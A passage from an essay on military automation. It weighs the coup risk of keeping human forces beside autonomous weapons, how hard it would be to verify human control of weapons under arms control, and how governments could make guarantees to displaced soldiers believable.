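Keeping a large human force alongside the autonomous one would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders. But it raises what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to seize it. If human units can defeat a ruler's machines when he attempts a self-coup, they can probably also defeat them in a coup of their own. A government has to decide whether it fears a self-coup or a military coup more. In a country with regular elections and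 no history of coups, there is a good case for accepting a slightly higher risk of a military coup.

Fear of foreign armies makes any of these limits harder to keep. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might insist on human control of their adversaries' weapons, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than hostile soldiers. Such an agreement would also preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders at home. But it would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count drones much more easily than they can find out who or what decides when they fire.

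Guarantees for displaced soldiers cost less than most of these measures, but the government has to make them believable while the soldiers can still resist. It could, for example, pay into an independent pension fund before the machines arrive. Jobs in the new force could also help, and the American plan for separate career paths may provide some, though not for everyone if the new force needs fewer people. Such guarantees are easiest to believe in countries with independent courts and stable budgets, where displaced officers are already least likely to attempt a coup.
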